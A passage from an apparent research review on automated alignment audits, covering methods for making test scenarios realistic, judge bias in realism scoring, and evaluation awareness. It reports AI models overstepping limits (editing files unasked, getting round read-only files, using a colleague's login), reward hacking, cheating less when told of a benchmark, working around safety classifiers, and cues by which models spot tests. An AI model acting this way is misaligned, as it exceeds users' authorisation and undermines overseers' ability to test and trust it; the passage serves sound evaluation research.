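Chat scenarios were also difficult. In sycophancy audits, Kissane and colleagues gave the auditor a file of real users' messages for inspiration, with little effect. In a companion experiment, the auditor could call a second model that had seen many real messages and imitated them. This raised the win rate of the opening message from 23 to 47 per cent but did not improve the win rate of whole conversations. The judge cited unrealistic user behaviour in 7 per cent of cases instead of 21, but still cited the neat way the story developed and the harmful subject.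 This suggests that a conversation can look planned even when each message is convincing on its own.

Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, start each scenario from a real coding session instead of writing a beginning. They cut the session partway through and let the auditor continue it for up to three exchanges, towards a chosen situation. The judge scores only what the target does after the cut. Lim and Neo ran 900 audits, using 100 real sessions, three situations and three target models.

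They measured realism on 90 of these, which continued ten of the sessions. The average win rate was 0.42, against 0.43 for the original sessions and 0.29 for audits of the same situations that the auditor built from scratch. In the 900 audits, five targets produced text questioning whether something was artificial, and none produced text stating that it was in a test. The original sessions' 0.43 is a better standard than 0.50 because it is the win rate this judge gives to real work of the same kind. However, the judge saw the real beginning of each session along with the invented continuation, so the 0.42 partly reflects text that no auditor wrote.

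Lim and Neo chose situations that test for overeagerness, which means doing more than the user authorised. In one, the user only asked questions, but Kimi K3 edited files in 31 of 100 audits. In another, a file that the target needed to change was read-only, and the targets tried to get round this in 87 to 94 of 100 audits. Even in a realistic session, they may have taken the error for a fault instead of a rule, so Lim and Neo repeated the test with a written rule against editing read-only files. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro then stopped doing this completely, but Kimi K3 still broke the rule in 13 of 100 audits.

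In a third situation, a colleague's login details were in a nearby file, and the targets used them in only 1 to 6 of 100 audits. Some never ran a command that would have revealed the details. As with Petri 2.0, a low rate can mean that the target never faced the choice.

### Revising each message before the target sees it

Real material has to be collected for each kind of task. Ahlqvist and colleagues instead spend more computation on each of the auditor's actions, a method they call critique refinement:

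1. The auditor drafts its next action, such as a user message or a tool result.
2. A second copy of the target model reads the conversation and the draft, and explains how to make it look more like real use.
3. The auditor rewrites the draft.
4. Another copy of the target compares the two versions and picks the more realistic one.

In the main version, the auditor starts four drafts and puts each through two rounds of revision. The four winners then compete in pairs, and the auditor sends the overall winner to the target.

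Ahlqvist and colleagues also built DISH, which runs the target inside real coding software, such as Claude Code. The target receives that software's real system prompt and tool definitions, while the auditor still supplies the user's messages and the tool results. The table shows realism win rates, with each target's own model as the judge. The critique refinement figures come from 149 seed instructions and the DISH figures from 24 about coding, so the two pairs of columns have different baselines.

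| Target | Standard Petri | Critique refinement | Standard Petri, coding | DISH, coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 9% | 21% |
| Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 1% | 3% |

The relative gains are large, but Sonnet 4.6 still picked out the refined audit in 74 per cent of pairs, and the other three models did so in at least 77 per cent. Only the DISH results for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 were statistically significant. In the coding audits, using both methods together gave the highest win rate for every target.

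Ahlqvist and colleagues also tried using extra computation for longer audits, giving the auditor 235 turns instead of 30, spread over several branches of the conversation. For Sonnet 4.6, the most realistic branch had a win rate of 18 per cent, against 28 per cent for critique refinement on the same seeds. They chose the branch using one set of real transcripts and measured it against another, so that lucky comparisons could not inflate the figure. But the longer audits did find more concerning behaviour, so they are the better use of computation for a researcher who mainly wants examples of bad behaviour from current models.

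Making an audit more realistic can also make it serve its purpose less well. Scores for how closely the audits of GPT-5.5 followed the seed instruction fell from 0.88 to 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1. The drop was caused by GPT-5.5's advice as critic. About 9 per cent of its critiques took the audit's purpose into account, compared with 49 per cent of Opus 4.8's. In a small test with ten audits, using Opus 4.8 as the critic reversed most of the drop.

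Another approach is to plan the whole environment beforehand. In one trial, language models wrote a short story about how a coding agent might sabotage its work, then turned it into a blueprint that fixed the files, the tools and the auditor's role. The researchers tested Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on 16 scenarios, running each five times with a blueprint and five times without. With a blueprint, the environment stayed nearly the same across the five runs, which makes them comparable, whereas the standard auditor invented a new environment each time. There is only weak evidence that blueprints also make the scenarios more realistic. Gemini remarked on being in a test in three standard audits and in none with blueprints, but if three such cases fell at random into two equal groups, all three would land in the same group a quarter of the time. None of the 160 audits showed clear sabotage.

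### How much the win rate depends on the judge

A win rate depends on the judge as well as the audit. Using an earlier version of critique refinement, Ahlqvist and colleagues measured a win rate for standard Petri audits of 66 per cent when Haiku 4.5 was both target and judge, 12 per cent when Sonnet 4.6 was both, and 3 per cent when Opus 4.7 was both. The audits also differed, because each had a different target, but Kissane and colleagues found that changing the target has little effect and changing the judge has a large one. A high win rate may therefore only mean that the judge is poor at spotting tests.

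The order of the transcripts matters too. When researchers swapped it, Sonnet 4.5 picked the audit 30 to 43 percentage points more often in second place than in first, and Opus 4.5 did so 7 to 9 points more often. Alternating the order is an easy remedy. Suppose a judge recognises the audit and rejects it in 40 per cent of pairs, and picks whichever transcript comes second in the rest. The audit is then picked in 60 per cent of pairs if it always comes second, in none if it always comes first, and in 30 per cent if the order alternates.

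Single ratings and paired comparisons still gave different results. When the same judges rated transcripts one at a time, every audit had a lower average score than every real conversation, which would imply that audits never win a paired comparison. In pairs with balanced order, audits won 28 to 45 per cent of the time with Sonnet 4.5 and 4 to 7 per cent with Opus 4.5. The study used only ten audits and ten real conversations. The single ratings should be taken seriously because a target also sees one conversation at a time, but Kissane and colleagues had found that judges rating this way mark some real conversations as unrealistic.

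### Optimising against the judge that grades the result

Critique refinement raises a problem that also arose with image generators and validators, because separate copies of the target suggest the changes, choose between versions and measure the win rate. If the model recognises tests mainly by their perfect spelling, the auditor will learn to add typing errors, and the win rate will rise even if the tool results are still impossible. Another judge, or a later model, could recognise the audit immediately.

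There is still a good argument for using the target, because the test could be spoiled if the target recognises it. Other evidence suggests that the gains are not specific to one judge. The Claude models remarked less often on being tested, as scored by Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and early trials with other judges of realism still showed improvements. But a model that stops remarking on a test may still recognise it, and humans did not check most of the judges' scores.

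A capable model acting as critic could also recommend changes that leave a recognisable trace, so that it could identify tests later. Ahlqvist and colleagues saw no sign of this, though they did not investigate it. The simplest protection is to keep some judges, preferably from other developers, and some real transcripts out of the optimisation and use them only for the final measurement.

### When realism rises and behaviour stays the same

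The steady rate of reward hacking in Kissane and colleagues' study could mean that Sonnet 4.5 behaves the same whether or not it recognises a test. It could also mean that the model still recognised most of the improved audits, since those audits lost about two thirds of their comparisons. Kissane and colleagues suggest that a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain that it is being tested.

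The comparison also needs enough audits to detect a difference. Suppose a model hacks in 10 per cent of the conversations it takes for tests and 40 per cent of those it takes for real, and that the new material raises the share it takes for real from 5 to 33 per cent. Its overall hacking rate would rise from 11.5 to 19.9 per cent. With 50 audits in each condition, a difference of this size would be statistically significant only about one time in five. An 80 per cent chance of detecting it would require about 290 audits in each condition.

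A change in behaviour can also be hard to interpret. After critique refinement, concerning behaviour rose for Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash but fell for GPT-5.5. Ahlqvist and colleagues found that refinement had made the audits less blunt, more gradual and longer for every target, and that the targets responded differently. In standard audits, GPT-5.5 often took drastic steps such as emailing a regulator, typically when it had found documented wrongdoing, had been bluntly ordered to drop the matter and had nobody else to turn to. The realistic audits contained no such situation, and their harmful requests were subtler. Sonnet 4.6 and, to a lesser degree, Opus 4.8 went along with these requests more often, but GPT-5.5 did not. Because the situations changed along with the realism, neither the rise nor the fall shows the effect of evaluation awareness alone.

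To isolate the effect of awareness, an experimenter can keep the scenario fixed and vary only what the target is told about it. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, took a task that invites cheating and added one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while Fable 5.1's went from 57 to 53. The result is tentative because it comes from a few days' work on one environment, and the line may also act as a warning that someone will check. Still, the difference between two successive models suggests that a finding of no effect, such as the one for Sonnet 4.5, may not hold for newer models.

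### Practice in late 2026

Anthropic has used Petri in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. The third version adds DISH and Bloom. Anthropic has handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that no AI developer controls it.

Developers also limit what they report because of evaluation awareness. In the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5 (a document describing the model and its tests), Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of extreme scenarios because the model so often remarked that they were tests (quoted in Willison, 2025). Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 makes more such remarks than earlier models and that its internal activations largely distinguish tests from real use, but that the effects on its behaviour have been modest so far.

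Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 combines the automated audit with other evidence, including analysis of the model's activations and monitoring of its use inside the company. The monitoring found the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, or starting helper agents with those checks disabled, in fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored completions. Monitoring real use avoids the risk that artificial-looking scenarios will mislead testers, but outside researchers have no access to this data.

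For the Mythos 5.2 card, an investigator with access to the model's internals reviews each audit, and a judge scores how far the model's recognition of the test shaped what it did (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). A score of 6 or more means that the evidence connects this recognition to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43 per cent of audits, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. cheema objects that the card gives little indication of whether these choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, a reader can't tell how far to adjust the audit's other scores.
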